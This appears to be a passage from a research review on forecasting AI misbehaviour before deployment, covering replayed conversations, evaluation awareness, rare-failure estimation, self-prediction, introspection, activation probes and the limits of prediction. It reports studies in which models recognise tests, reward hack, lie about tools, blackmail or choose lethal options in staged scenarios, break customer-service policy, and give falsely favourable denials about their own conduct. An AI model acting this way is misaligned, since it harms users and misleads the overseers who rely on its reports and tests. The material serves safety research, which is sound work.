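Evaluation awareness can make a forecast wrong however large the sample. Williams and colleagues used GPT-5.2 throughout to measure how recognisable their simulations were. A separate copy of the model read each full conversation or task record and decided whether it came from real use or a test.

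The copy classified 98.9 to 100% of the runs in each group of ordinary tests as tests. It seemed to recognise them from obvious features of the format, such as exam-style questions or a request to save the answer in a file called "solution.py". It also classified 5.38% of real conversations as tests, often because a user was trying the model out or asking for help with schoolwork. For simulated deployment the figure was 5.1%, so the copy had essentially no ability to tell a replayed conversation from a real one.

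They also searched the model's chain of thought for signs that it suspected a test. In the two groups of tests designed to catch misaligned behaviour, it explicitly considered that it might be in an alignment test in 1.2% to 26.8% of runs, compared with 0.018% of real conversations. On every measure, the rate in simulated conversations was within a factor of 2.6 of the rate in real ones.

Nearly all of a replayed chat is real, so the model has few clues that it is being tested. But in this comparison, GPT-5.2 was continuing its own conversations. In a real forecast, the new model continues conversations begun by an older one, and the earlier replies might not resemble its own. OpenAI later reported that GPT-5.6 Sol very rarely reasoned about being graded or monitored during simulated deployment. That is reassuring as long as a model that recognised the simulation would mention it in its reasoning.

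### Forecasts from public conversations

An outside evaluator has no access to OpenAI's logs but could replay public conversations instead. WildChat is a collection of a million chats from 2023 and 2024 by users who agreed to publication in return for free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Williams and colleagues replayed 100,000 of these chats with three newer models. The forecasts were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for forecasts based on recent OpenAI conversations. Using the WildChat forecasts to pick the better-behaved of two models gave the right answer 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

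That average accuracy is surprisingly good for conversations two or three years out of date, but the forecasts are much worse for some kinds of misbehaviour. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) extended the comparison to five models and found errors about 37 times larger for the six kinds most connected with agents, such as lying about tools. WildChat contains little that resembles an agent's work. About two-thirds of the sampled conversations have at most two user messages, and 3% contain only a greeting.

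Outsiders usually can't see a model's private reasoning either. When the graders couldn't read it, the average error for misaligned conduct rose only from 3.6-fold to 4.0-fold, although forecasts of concealed uncertainty became about three times worse. An evaluator could therefore still get a useful estimate of how often a new chatbot will mislead people in conversation. For the customer-service agent, which opens files and sends messages, the company's own logs are much more valuable.

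### Failures too rare for the sample

Suppose the agent does something catastrophic in one of every 10 million conversations, and the company simulates 1 million. The chance that the failure appears at least once is

1 − (1 − 1/10,000,000)^1,000,000 ≈ 1 − e^(−0.1) ≈ 9.5%

Nine times out of ten, the company doesn't see the failure. It would need about 30 million simulated conversations for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

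No possible result from a sample of a million conversations comes close to a true failure rate of one in ten million. One failure in the sample suggests a rate ten times too high. If none appears, adding half an event, as Williams and colleagues do, gives a forecast of 0.5 per million, which is still five times too high. OpenAI says its simulations can't be expected to measure anything rarer than about 1 in 200,000 messages.

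The automated audit has a similar limit. It found no new kind of misbehaviour in about 700,000 real GPT-5.4 conversations, as the team had predicted. This is evidence that no new kind occurs in more than about 0.003% of replies (about 20 cases in the sample), but only if the audit catches every fault that appears at least ten times.

### Extrapolating from the riskiest prompts

A prompt with a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a leak will almost certainly get a safe reply if it is tried once, but it is still more dangerous than a prompt with a 1 in a billion chance. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) use such differences to forecast failures before they occur. They call a prompt's chance of producing the bad behaviour its elicitation probability, p, and study how the highest values of p grow as the number of prompts increases.

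They first convert each p into a score:

ψ = −log(−log p)

The score rises with p. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with record floods and similar events, gives reasons to expect a simple pattern among the highest scores. The logarithm of the share of prompts that score above ψ should fall roughly along a straight line, aψ + b, where a is negative. Jones and colleagues fit this line to the ten highest scores in the test. To forecast the riskiest prompt among n, they find the score that only one prompt in n should exceed:

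ψₙ = −(log n + b)/a

They then convert the score back into a probability, p = exp(−exp(−ψₙ)).

Suppose the company tests 1,000 prompts. One in a hundred has at least a 10⁻⁶ chance of producing a leak, and one in a thousand has at least a 10⁻⁴ chance. The exponent has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4. On a straight line, each further tenfold increase in the number of prompts shrinks it by another third, to 2.67 and then 1.78. The riskiest prompt among 10,000 should cause a leak about 0.2% of the time, and the riskiest among 100,000 about 1.7% of the time. Sampling one reply to each of the original 1,000 prompts would probably have found no leaks.

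Jones and colleagues tried this on requests for instructions to make dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used samples of 100 to 1,000 requests to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, but the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or about 50-fold, so some of the misses must have been very large. Underestimating is the more dangerous mistake before a release, and the forecasts were too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a curve to all the scores.

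The method assumes that prompts after release come from the same distribution as the prompts in the test. It also depends on only ten data points, and the experiments went no more than three orders of magnitude beyond the size of the test. Deployment simulation could supply recent real prompts that are closer to those seen after release, but these can't reflect how users change their requests as they learn what works on the new model.

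### Measuring a tiny probability directly

This method requires p for each prompt, and measuring a probability of 1 in a million by sampling alone takes millions of replies. Jones and colleagues mostly avoided this sampling by computing the probability of one fixed harmful sentence, which leaves out replies that give the same information in other words.

Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, offer a better solution based on importance sampling, a standard statistical technique. They make a deliberately unsafe copy of the model by adding a fixed pattern to its activations, which makes harmful replies common. They sample from the copy and then correct for having done so. If the copy writes a certain harmful reply with probability 1 in 10, and the original with probability 1 in 100,000, each appearance of that reply counts as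 only 1/10,000 of a failure. With k replies from the copy, the estimate is

p ≈ (1/k) Σ (probability under the original ÷ probability under the copy)

where the sum includes only the harmful replies. The estimates matched brute-force results with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and 500 replies were enough to measure a probability of around 1 in 10,000.

A test that takes one reply per prompt can also miss a lot of harmful behaviour. Angell and colleagues gave 313 harmful requests to Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model from Meta. Its most likely reply was harmful for 1.6% of the requests, but when they sampled 10,000 replies to each, 74% of the requests got at least one harmful answer. Harmless-looking changes in wording also made a large difference. The model Phi-4 had about a 1 in a million chance of giving a harmful answer to one question about spreading xenophobic attitudes, but an estimated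 19% chance for the worst of 25 paraphrases. A forecaster who has measured one version of a question very precisely may therefore still know little about the risk from customers who phrase it differently, which is a good reason to start from a large sample of real prompts.

The main danger in importance sampling is that the unsafe copy may fail in different ways from the original. If the original has two ways of leaking data and the copy almost never uses one of them, the estimate will usually miss that one and be too low. In *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) train the copy to produce the failure while penalising it for drifting too far from the original. They estimated events as rare as 1 in a billion, on two small models and for events whose true probability they could establish independently. For events rarer than 1 in 10 million, 95%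 of the estimates on the smaller model were, on average, within a factor of about 16 (1.2 orders of magnitude) of the true probability. That margin is wide, but small enough to distinguish a failure that might happen once a year from one that would happen every day.

A developer that has trained a fault out of its model can also estimate how often the fault still occurs by reversing the effect of the training. Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026), in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, compare the token probabilities before and after safety training, then shift them in the opposite direction until the fault becomes common. In their main example, a model had learned to write code that compares passwords without revealing information through timing. The reversed version wrote the insecure comparison in 124 of 1,024 attempts. From the probabilities of those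 failures, they calculated how quickly the rate falls as the training is restored, and extrapolated back to the real model. Of 41 estimates, 37 were within a factor of three of direct measurements, for rates down to about 1 in 100,000.

All three methods need access to the model's internals or its full token probabilities, and they sample from an altered version of the model. In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) sample only from the original. They generate many replies at once and repeatedly shift sampling effort towards the unfinished ones whose activations suggest a coming failure. This avoids the mismatch between the altered and original models, but it still requires access to the activations.

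With any of these methods, the company could estimate the chance of a leak in a given conversation even when that chance is far too small for ordinary sampling to detect. But it has to define a leak in advance, and it needs a grader that reliably recognises one. Angell and colleagues tested only single replies from models that don't reason before answering. A long task with tools would require simulating everything the agent interacts with. To find a failure nobody has thought of, the company still depends on the automated audit, which can detect it only if it turns up in the sample.

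## Forecasting behaviour without running the same situation

Suppose the company now wants its agent to issue refunds as well as answer questions. The company wants to know when the agent would give a refund to a customer who isn't entitled to one, but it has no old conversations about refunds to replay. It could ask the agent, or give another AI model the agent's record on earlier tests and have that model make the forecast. It could also look up how other models handle refunds, test the agent on invented refund requests, or look for warning signs in the agent's activations.

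Blandfort and Pawar compared the first four approaches on the same models and tests. Asking the agent about itself did worst.

### Comparing the predictors

Seven of the nine evaluations cover demographic bias, exam questions, giving in to pushback, choosing wrong answers that earn more points, lying under pressure, misusing tools under pressure, and harmful acts such as blackmail in staged workplace scenarios. The other two concern an airline's customer-service agent. A simulated customer keeps demanding something that the airline's policy forbids, and the agent has tools that would let it grant the request. One evaluation measures how often the agent breaks the policy, and the other how often it passes the customer to a human.

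The study has 12 model entries. Six are small or mid-sized models, and the other six are Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, each with reasoning on and off. Blandfort and Pawar scored 15 prediction methods by how well their forecasts correlated with the measured rates. They chose the prompts and settings on one part of the data, wrote down their main claims, and then scored everything once on the rest.

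The methods differ in what the predictor sees, which ranges from a short description of the situation to the exact test questions. They also differ in whom the question is about. A model can be asked how often it would change its answer, or how often a capable AI agent would. A model that has knowledge specific to itself should do better on the first question.

| Predictor | Mean correlation | Median share of the noise ceiling |
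|---|---|---|
| The model, from a description of the situation | 0.04 | 0% |
| The model's behaviour in invented scenarios | 0.14 | 10% |
| The model, shown the exact questions | 0.24 | 27% |
| The model, shown the exact questions but asked about AI agents in general | 0.28 | 36% |
| An outside analyst that reads the model's record | 0.30 | 37% |
| The average measured behaviour of other models | 0.53 | 69% |

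Asking a model about itself from a description was almost useless for predicting its behaviour. The answers were stable when Blandfort and Pawar repeated the questions, so noise in the answers doesn't explain the failure. Showing the model the exact questions helped, but asking about AI agents in general worked about as well, and the difference between 0.24 and 0.28 could easily be chance.

Seeing its own record didn't give a model any special advantage either. When a model saw its measured rates in other conditions, its predictions for the remaining ones had a correlation of 0.19 with the measured rates. The analyst, an older model called Claude Sonnet 4, scored 0.28 with the same record in the same format. Claude Sonnet 4 may just be a better analyst, so Blandfort and Pawar also had six models read each other's records. On average, a model predicted no better from its own record than from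 another model's.

The average of other models' answers about themselves predicted the target model's behaviour better than its own answers did (0.35 against 0.24). This comparison slightly favours the other models, because averaging removes some of the errors in their answers. Without averaging, a model's answers had a correlation of 0.27 with its own behaviour and 0.25 with that of other models. The models seem to have been mostly describing what AI assistants tend to do.

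The study detected no advantage for the frontier models' self-reports over those of the smaller models. On the four evaluations suitable for the comparison, the frontier models' self-reports scored 0.02 higher, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.12 to 0.17, so a modest improvement with scale is still possible.

### What other models' behaviour can tell a forecaster

The noise ceiling in the table is the best correlation that noisy measurements allow. Blandfort and Pawar estimate it by treating the measured rates as the truth, simulating two repeats of the experiment and correlating the results, 300 times for each model and evaluation. If the repeats have an average correlation of 0.64, a perfect predictor would have a correlation of about √0.64 = 0.8 with either one, because its predictions contain no noise. A predictor that scored 0.4 would then reach half the ceiling. Blandfort and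 Pawar exclude cases where the repeats have a correlation below 0.5.

The average of other models comes closest to the ceiling, but it uses no information about the target model, so its forecast is nearly the same for every target. It does well when a situation affects most models in the same way. Its correlation was 0.83 on exam questions, because models tend to do worse on the same subjects, and −0.09 on the airline agent's policy violations.

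Squaring a correlation gives the share of variation that it accounts for. If r is the correlation with the average of other models and c is the noise ceiling, the share of reliable variation that is specific to the target is

1 − (r/c)²

With r = 0.6 and c = 0.8, this is about 44%. Blandfort and Pawar estimate it at about 4% for exam questions and 97% for violations of the airline's policy. These figures depend on which models are compared, and models may be unable to report some of the specific variation. But they show that a model's failure to predict how it differs from other models is informative for the policy violations, where the airline agents did differ, and much less so for the exam questions, where there was hardly any difference to report.

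The airline's policy is the closest match to the refund problem, and no method scored above 0.24 on it. The estimates are rough because each model had only seven test conditions. The methods that used the exact task were given only its opening, and much depends on how the customer reacts. Still, the company has little reason to trust any of these methods to predict which refund requests its agent will mishandle. Even using the average of other models requires someone to have measured how those models handle similar requests.

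### Inventing similar situations

If the company can't find real refund requests, it can have an AI model write some. In Blandfort and Pawar's version, GPT-5.5 wrote 25 scripts for each condition from a short description. The target played through each script twice, and a grader counted how often the target misbehaved. This was the most expensive of the methods, and on average it predicted little.

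It was, however, the best method on the staged workplace scenarios, where an agent might blackmail someone or let a person die to protect its goal. The correlation there was 0.56, but it fell to 0.27 when GPT-5.5 could see the real test prompts. GPT-5.5 then imitated their format, such as an inbox full of emails, but usually failed to recreate the conflict that led models to misbehave. In its copies of the scenario in which someone could die, the models almost always behaved well, although some chose the lethal option in up to 85% of the real runs. When GPT-5.5 had only the description, it wrote simpler scenarios that went straight to the decision.

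It is therefore more important for an invented refund request to put the right pressure on the agent than to include a realistic-looking account page. This is hard to do for a failure nobody has seen yet, because nobody knows which pressure matters. Replaying real conversations avoids this problem because they already contain the pressure that customers put on the agent.

### Why self-reports are too favourable

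The models' self-reports from a description were also too low, on average 19 percentage points below the measured rates. For misuse of tools under pressure, they were 42 points too low, and every model gave the same flat denial for every condition.

Some of this underprediction comes from asking models about themselves. On the six evaluations where a high rate is harmful, models gave predictions 15 points lower when asked about "you" than when asked about AI agents in general. The gap was 9 points when the models saw the exact questions. On exam questions, where a high rate is flattering, asking about "you" raised the prediction. Blandfort and Pawar added this analysis after seeing the test results, so it is weaker evidence than the claims they wrote down in advance, which included the prediction that self-reports would be too low.

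The subject of the question seems to affect what kind of answer the models give. They tended to estimate a frequency when asked about a typical AI agent, but when asked what they themselves would do, they tended to state a rule ("I would not"), which became a forecast of exactly zero. In a follow-up with six models, 72% of the answers about "you" were exactly zero, compared with 49% when the same question had a different subject.

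More explicit questions made the denials worse. One Gemini model estimated its rate of reward hacking at 75% from a vague description, but at 0% when the question specified that this meant choosing a wrong answer for points. Blandfort and Pawar also tried a technique that survey researchers use for embarrassing topics. The model gives only the number of listed behaviours it would engage in, and the researcher compares the counts from lists with and without the sensitive item. The resulting predictions had no correlation with behaviour.

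So if the company asks its agent about refunds, it should ask how often a capable AI agent would give one wrongly, rather than how often this agent would. The answer will be about as accurate and less flattering, but the company won't learn much from it about this particular agent.

### Whether models have privileged knowledge of themselves

People can often report what they are thinking without inferring it from their own behaviour, as an onlooker would have to. Philosophers call this privileged access. If language models had it, asking them might eventually become a good way to forecast what they do. *Looking Inward* (Binder, Chua and colleagues, 2024) reported evidence that models have privileged access, and researchers have disagreed since then about whether they do.

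"Looking Inward" compares how well two models predict the answers of one of them. Meta's Llama 3.1 70B was trained on facts about its own answers, and OpenAI's GPT-4o was trained on the same facts about Llama. Each then had to predict a property of Llama's answer to a new prompt, such as its second character, without reasoning first. Llama was right 48.5% of the time and GPT-4o 31.8%, although GPT-4o was the more capable model. When the models instead predicted GPT-4o's answers, GPT-4o was right 49.4% of the time and Llama 36.6%. More training data didn't close the gap.

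In a second experiment, Binder and colleagues took a GPT-4o that had learned to predict itself and changed its behaviour by training it on 1,000 answers from another company's model. Although this training included no questions about its new habits, its predictions matched its new behaviour more often (35.4%) than its old behaviour (21.7%). They suggest that the model simulates itself. When asked for the second character of its continuation of "Near the summits of Mount", for example, it may internally produce "Fuji" and then read off the "u".

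One objection is that GPT-4o may be a poor stand-in for Llama. *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) points out that if two models differ in their training data or built-in biases, one may predict itself better than the other can for that reason alone, without any introspection. Similar models should predict each other well, so the fair comparison would be with a model closely resembling Llama. An advantage over a less similar model is much weaker evidence of introspection.

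*Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (Song, Lederman and colleagues, 2025) proposes a stricter definition of introspection. A model introspects only if it learns about its internal state by a process more reliable than any an outsider could use with the same amount of computation or less. Someone who reads their own temperature off a thermometer learns something about themselves but isn't introspecting in this sense, because anyone else in the room could read it too.

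In one test, four models wrote a sentence and then judged whether their sampling temperature was high or low. When the prompt asked for a "crazy" sentence, they nearly always answered "high", whatever the real setting. They judged their own temperature no better than another model's, and did no better than chance on either. This is a clear failure, but temperature may be an unfair test, because the setting changes a model's output probabilities after the model has computed them.

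The tests published in 2026 gave conflicting results. *Me, Myself, and π* (Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) found that, without special training, models predicted themselves better than other models predicted them (p = 0.021). The tasks included naming a particular word in the answer they were about to give and choosing the question that had produced a given reply. However, the other models had no examples of the target's behaviour to learn from, so this result is especially open to the objection about similarity.

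They also asked GPT-5.2 to predict, without reasoning, what it would choose in ethical dilemmas after reasoning. These predictions were much closer to its eventual choices than its immediate answers were. That might be privileged access, or the question might just have prompted the model to consider the dilemma more broadly. Naphade and colleagues found that such questions spread a smaller model's attention over more of the text.

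Two other studies found no special advantage for models predicting their own behaviour. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) trained two small models, one Qwen and one Llama, to predict how changes to a prompt would affect an answer. Each learned to predict the other as well as it predicted itself. *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* (2026) also found no consistent advantage of this kind when comparing a Llama and a Qwen model. It found that the explaining model's general ability mattered at least as much as whether the behaviour was its own.

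In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Anthropic researcher Lindsey (2026) tested introspection without relying on the comparison between models. Lindsey added the activation pattern for a concept, such as text in capital letters, to a model's activations and asked the model whether it noticed an injected thought. Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, the most capable models in the study, detected and named the concept about 20% of the time under the best conditions. They sometimes did so before writing anything that could have given the concept away. This is good evidence that a report can depend on an internal state that the model hasn't put into words. But such a low detection rate makes these reports of little use to a forecaster, and detecting a planted concept doesn't show that a model can predict its own behaviour, such as how it would handle refunds.

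### What happens when a model learns to predict itself

Another result from Blandfort and Pawar may explain some of this disagreement. They repeated Binder's kind of training on four open models and got the same improvement. Llama's accuracy at predicting its own answer to a single prompt rose from 45.8% to 73.6%, but its reports of how often it does things across many situations hardly improved (the correlation rose from 0.18 to 0.19).

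They suggest that when a model reads a prompt, its activations already contain information about its next answer, so training only has to connect that information to the report. A rate over many situations isn't present in any single computation, so the model would have to learn it as a separate fact about itself. This is a hypothesis, but it fits the limits that Binder and colleagues found. Their models couldn't predict the main character of a story they would write or the length of their response. The models also had no advantage over another model in predicting whether they would give in when a user asked "Are you sure?" Llama predicted this about itself with 74.5% accuracy, and GPT-4o predicted it about Llama with 76.5%.

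Self-prediction therefore works best when a company has the exact prompt, but the company could then run the model on it instead, as Binder and colleagues acknowledge. The refund team wants to know how the model will respond to prompts the team doesn't have.

Blandfort and Pawar also tried teaching models their rates directly. Across 151 categories of question, they measured how strongly each model tended to answer "yes" regardless of content, and trained it on records of its own answers. The models became better at predicting this tendency in new categories, but the training also changed the tendency, by about 27 percentage points in Llama and about 5 in Gemma, a Google model. A trained model's predictions therefore partly describe how it behaved before the training. Measuring and retraining it would change its behaviour again, and the process would settle only if those changes became small.

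Part of the apparent gain came from this training making Gemma more typical, and therefore easier for anyone to predict. Gemma's self-reports about demographic bias improved by 0.41, but forecasts from the average of other models, which use no information from Gemma, also improved by 0.12. The gains didn't spread reliably to other evaluations.

### Whether explanations help others predict a model

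A model might be bad at forecasting its own behaviour and still give useful reasons for a decision it has just made. If the agent refuses a refund and explains that the customer's receipt was too old, the company can guess what the agent will do with a newer receipt.

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, measured how much such explanations help. A target model answers a yes-or-no question, such as whether a patient with certain symptoms has heart disease, and explains its answer. A second model then predicts the target's answer about a similar patient who differs in one or two details, first without the explanation and then with it. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

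(accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without)

If the second model is right 80% of the time without the explanation and 86% with it, the score is 0.06/0.20, or 30%. Across 18 models and 7,000 pairs of questions, explanations from every target helped, with scores from 11% to 37%. Accuracy rose by 4 to 11 percentage points.

Some of that benefit might come from any sensible explanation. To check, Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one from a model in a different family that had given the same answer. The targets' own explanations scored higher in all five model families, by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points. In some families, this small advantage could come from the target having seen its private reasoning, but it also appeared in the Gemma models, which don't reason before answering. This is probably the best recent evidence for privileged self-knowledge.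 Still, most of the benefit came from information another model could supply, since the substituted explanations scored 28% to 33%.

*From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) argues that models' explanations are unlikely to reflect real introspection, and that tests of their honesty are unreliable when the same prompt can produce different answers. Mayne and colleagues estimated the effect of that randomness for two models. A predictor that always knew the most likely answer would have scored 78% for one model and 91% for the other. The explanations scored about 35% for both, so most of the shortfall was not due to randomness.

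Between 5% and 15% of the explanations were so misleading that all five models making predictions got the next answer wrong. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose whether a car should carry on and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. It chose to carry on, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When the men and women changed places, it chose to swerve and kill the men.

The explanations helped least with moral dilemmas of this kind (6%) and most with diagnosing diabetes (43%). All the main tests used short profiles with a yes-or-no answer, and the models had no obvious reason to hide their motives, but an agent that wanted to issue improper refunds might. For routine decisions, though, asking the agent to explain each refund looks more useful than asking it to predict its refund policy.

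### Reading the model's activations

Someone with the model's weights can look in its activations for signs of the answer it will give. In *Context-Answer Metamodels*, He and Jiralerspong (2026) tested how much of an answer is predictable before the model writes its first token. They had the open model Qwen3.5-9B answer 500,000 prompts from a collection of real chats four times each, and recorded one layer's average activations over each answer. They then trained a second network to predict that average from the activations the model produced while reading the prompt.

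The best network explained 88% of the variation in the answers' average activations on new prompts from the same collection, and 76% and 72% on two unfamiliar sets of prompts. These figures cover only predictions of the model's internal state. To predict its behaviour, He and Jiralerspong trained simple classifiers to recognise unwanted behaviour, such as deception, from the activations of real answers, then applied them to the predicted activations. For all four groups of behaviour they tried, this worked better than predicting the behaviour directly from the prompt's activations, though sometimes only slightly.

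Building this predictor requires the target's activations on a large number of its own answers, so an outside evaluator who can only send prompts and read replies can't build it. Once built, it can make forecasts from another model's activations. When He and Jiralerspong gave the predictor activations from Qwen2.5, an older model, reading the same prompts, it still explained 81% of the variation in Qwen3.5's answers, compared with 86% using Qwen3.5's own activations and the same amount of training data. As with the behaviour of other models, the answers were predictable mostly because of the situation, not because of anything peculiar to the target.

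The method also needs the actual prompt, so the company can't use it to predict how the agent will handle refund requests that nobody has written yet. Once the agent is at work, the company could use the method to check each request and pause the agent before it writes anything.

Simpler tools, called probes, use a model's activations to predict one chosen outcome, and their accuracy varies a lot. A common score is the probability that a probe ranks a random case with the outcome above a random case without it, so guessing scores 0.5. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026) reports that a linear probe scored 0.64 at predicting whether OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B would solve a problem when it reasoned at length. A more flexible probe scored 0.76, so the longer reasoning seems to make the signal harder to read but not remove it.

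A more ambitious method uses an *activation oracle*, a language model that takes the target's activations as input and answers questions about them in ordinary language. The oracle is often a further-trained copy of the target. The company could ask it whether the agent is about to approve a refund. But *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) describes blind spots, where the oracle fails to report a concept that is present in the activations. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026) finds that an oracle's stated confidence is also unreliable, because uncertainty detectable in the oracle's own activations doesn't show up in what it writes.

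A probe that works on one set of examples may also fail on another. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) compares ten probes on a model trained to produce a particular marker. The best had a median score of 0.661 across four benchmarks. One of the others scored 0.931 on one benchmark and worse than chance on another. Before relying on a probe, the company would have to check it against cases where its own agent paid out wrongly, and it has no such cases yet.

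## Where prediction fails: new situations and agents that react to the forecast

The company has a long record of its agent answering questions and wants to know how the agent will handle refunds. It could try to infer this from the agent's beliefs, but *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) shows that such inference often does not yield a prediction. In principle, if the agent is competent and pursues a known goal, its past choices should show what it expects each action to achieve, and those expectations should imply what it will do next.

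In their analysis, the agent has a *world model*, an internal picture of what causes what, and chooses the option that is best according to this model. The observer can't see the world model but knows the agent's goal, and has watched the agent try each option often enough to know how it turns out. The agent is also *grounded*, which means it correctly expected the results of each option wherever the observer watched it. These assumptions all make prediction easier. No real customer-service agent fits them perfectly, but if prediction fails even under these assumptions, relaxing them won't help.

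An agent is *weakly predictable* in a new situation if the record rules out at least one option. The record rules out an option when some alternative is better in every world model that fits the record. The agent is *strongly predictable* if the record rules out every option but one. Weak predictability would be enough for the company if the record ruled out the option the company feared.

### A medical agent with two possible world models

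Suppose a medical AI chooses between treatment 0 and treatment 1 for a disease that also depends on blood pressure. Patients come in five equally common types, which differ in ways that nobody records. The hospital now wants to use the AI for patients who take a second drug that keeps their blood pressure high. The table shows who recovers without the second drug, and who would recover with it according to two world models.

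| Patient type | Usual blood pressure | Without second drug: treatment 0 | Treatment 1 | With it, world model A: treatment 0 | Treatment 1 | With it, world model B: treatment 0 | Treatment 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | high | no | yes | no | yes | no | yes |
| 2 | normal | no | yes | no | no | yes | no |
| 3 | normal | yes | no | no | yes | yes | no |
| 4 | high | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
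| 5 | normal | no | no | no | yes | yes | no |
| Share recovering | | 40% | 60% | 20% | 80% | 80% | 40% |

Both world models imply the same results without the second drug, so an AI using either one would have the same track record. With the second drug, an AI using world model A would recommend treatment 1 (80% against 20%), and an AI using world model B would recommend treatment 0 (80% against 40%). The models agree about types 1 and 4, whose blood pressure was high even without that drug, but disagree about the other three types because nobody has seen those patients with high blood pressure.

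The first theorem of Bellot and colleagues turns this reasoning into a general test. When the new situation fixes one variable at a certain value, and the agent knows nothing else about the patient, the test compares best and worst cases:

- worst case for a treatment = share of all patients who already had that value and recovered on the treatment
- best case = worst case + share of patients who didn't have that value

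The best case assumes that everyone in the unobserved group would recover, and the worst case assumes that none of them would. The range is 0.4 to 1.0 for treatment 1 and 0.2 to 0.8 for treatment 0. The record rules out a treatment only if its best case is below the other's worst case. Treatment 0's best case (0.8) is above treatment 1's worst case (0.4), and treatment 1's best case (1.0) is above treatment 0's worst case (0.2). The record therefore rules out neither treatment, so the AI isn't even weakly predictable. The test is exact, meaning that whenever it doesn't rule out an option, some world models fit the whole record and make that option the best choice.

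The result would be different if high blood pressure had been more common in the record. Suppose 90% of patients had it, and they recovered at the same rates as before (all of them on treatment 1 and half on treatment 0). Treatment 1 would then help at least 90% of patients with the second drug and treatment 0 at most 55%, so the AI would certainly choose treatment 1. In this example, the choice is certain when more than two-thirds of patients in the record have high blood pressure. A record is therefore useful for a new situation to the extent that it contains similar cases, and adding more cases doesn't help if none of them resemble the new situation.

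Vaguer changes make prediction harder. If the AI knows that something about blood pressure has changed but not what, Bellot and colleagues prove that no record can rule out any of its choices. Data about the new patients helps somewhat. But in their example of moving the AI to an older population, where 90% of patients have high blood pressure for unspecified reasons, their test still can't exclude either treatment. The bounds also widen if the AI is slightly wrong about familiar cases, or if its real goal is only correlated with the one the observer has measured.

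Several kinds of extra information would remove the ambiguity in the medical example or reduce it:

- The hospital could watch the AI treat patients who take the second drug, under supervision. A further theorem shows that experiments in additional settings, if the AI is competent there too, tighten the bounds.
- Someone who could read the AI's world model from its internals would know whether it was A or B.
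- Knowledge of the causal structure can help. If no hidden factor affected both blood pressure and recovery, patients with naturally high blood pressure would be a reliable guide to the others, and treatment 1 would be better. The AI would have to know this too.

Knowing what the second drug does to patients wouldn't be enough to predict what the AI will do, because the AI acts on its own model of the world, which may be wrong about situations it has never encountered.

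These theorems concern what an observer can prove. A forecaster who thinks world model A is much more plausible than B can still bet on treatment 1, and will often be right. As the airline and exam tests showed, the behaviour of other AI systems can inform such judgements, though unevenly. The theorems also assume that the observer has only a record of the agent's behaviour. A company that can stage the new situation can run a copy of its agent there and observe what it does, without inferring its beliefs. The theorems therefore matter most for situations that nobody can stage convincingly, such as an agent gaining real control over a company's accounts.

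### Programs that do the opposite of the forecast

A forecaster who can reproduce the situation perfectly may still fail if the agent learns the forecast. Ismael (2019), in *Determinism, Counterpredictive Devices, and the Impossibility of Laplacean Intelligences*, describes a box that flashes red when someone enters the forecast "green" and flashes green when someone enters "red". A program of a few lines could do the same with 0 and 1. The program is deterministic, and anyone who reads its code knows how it will respond to each input, but nobody can give it a correct forecast. A faster computer wouldn't help, because the program always responds after it receives the forecast.

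In *An Essential Unpredictability in Human Behavior* (1965), the philosopher Michael Scriven argues that an agent can defeat a forecast even if the predictor keeps it secret. He imagines a *contrapredictive* agent, which cares more about proving the predictor wrong than about which option it ends up with, and notes that this motive would be simple to program into a computer. If the agent has all the predictor's information and enough time to calculate, it can work out the forecast for itself and do something else. Scriven concludes that the predictor's information, however complete, must imply either a false forecast or none at all.

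In *Scriven on Human Unpredictability* (1966), Lewis and Richardson found a gap in this argument. The predictor can't finish its forecast without working through the agent's calculations, which include the agent's attempt to reproduce the forecast. To do that, the agent has to work through the predictor's calculations, including those about the agent. The amount of computing each needs therefore depends on how much the other does. Scriven had assumed, apparently without noticing, that both can have enough at the same time. Lewis and Richardson call this assumption the Compatibility Premise and see no reason to believe it.

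Without the Compatibility Premise, the predictor and the agent may not both finish their calculations. If only the predictor finishes, the agent never learns the forecast, and the forecast is right. If only the agent finishes, the predictor has to guess. For every agent there could be a predictor with enough computing power to forecast it, and for every predictor there could be an agent that evades it. Scriven needed a single agent that could evade every predictor, and that doesn't follow. An agent with no limit on how much it could calculate would evade them all, but Lewis and Richardson show that it would have to be capable of calculating forever unless the Compatibility Premise is true.

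Their reply is convincing for secret forecasts, but it doesn't apply to Ismael's box, which calculates almost nothing. Ismael points out that speed is irrelevant when the predictor has to reveal its forecast, because the forecast is then one of the causes of the act.

Much of the later discussion concerns whether this "paradox of predictability" tells us anything about determinism, the view that the past and the laws of nature fix the future. Syrakos (2024), in *Free will and the paradox of predictability*, denies that it shows a deterministic universe to be fundamentally unpredictable. An onlooker who knows that the predictor will enter "green", and who keeps quiet, can predict that the box will flash red. But the box can't fulfil any forecast it receives. Ismael adds that no predictor inside the universe could have the information that the paradox supposes. The facts it collects fix the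 future only if nothing else exists that could interfere, and it can't establish that from those facts, however many it has.

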